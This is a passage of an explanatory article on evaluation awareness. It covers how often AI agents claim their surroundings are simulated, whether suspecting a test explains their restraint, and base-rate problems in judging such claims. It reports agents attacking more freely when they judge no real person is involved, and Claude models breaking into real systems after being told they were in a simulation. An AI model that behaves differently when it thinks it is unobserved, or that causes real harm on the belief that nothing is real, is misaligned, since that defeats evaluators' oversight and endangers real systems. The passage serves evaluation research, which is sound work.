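An agent can also recognise that its surroundings are simulated without guessing why. It may attack more freely if it concludes that it is not dealing with a real person, whereas it may hold back if it concludes that someone is testing its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. Its reasoning also mentioned possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs where it attacked. That concern is hard to interpret because the agent usually also stated that the results were made up. The researchers left GPT-6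 Astra out of their main analysis of the July replays for this reason.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Comparing runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't wouldn't settle this, since the least realistic exercises may also be the least tempting. A fairer comparison would keep the exercise the same and change only the clues that it is a test. The institute is working on more realistic simulations.

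### When "it's only a simulation" is the right answer

Agents also say that they are in a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in its internal use of coding agents. Because real tasks vastly outnumber tests, even this small share can produce more false claims than true ones. If an agent says it is in a simulation in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real tasks, and one task in a thousand is a test, then in a million tasks it will be right 240 times and wrong about 7,600 times, so only about 3% of these claims will be true.

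Marking individual answers is also awkward. In July, Mythos 5 was wrong to say that the maintainer was simulated. In the replays, the same statement was literally true because another model was inventing everything the agent saw. The researchers therefore judged whether the agent's reasons supported its conclusion, much as the text-game quiz gives no credit for lucky guesses. The same problem weakens one of their experiments, in which they told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real, but it isn't clear what a sensible investigator should have inferred from invented evidence.

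An agent can also mistake a real task for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. At the start of those runs, an agent could reasonably have answered "this is a simulation", although that was false. It is more useful to ask whether the agent revised that answer when the evidence changed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence about a model even when the model states in its reasoning that nothing is real.
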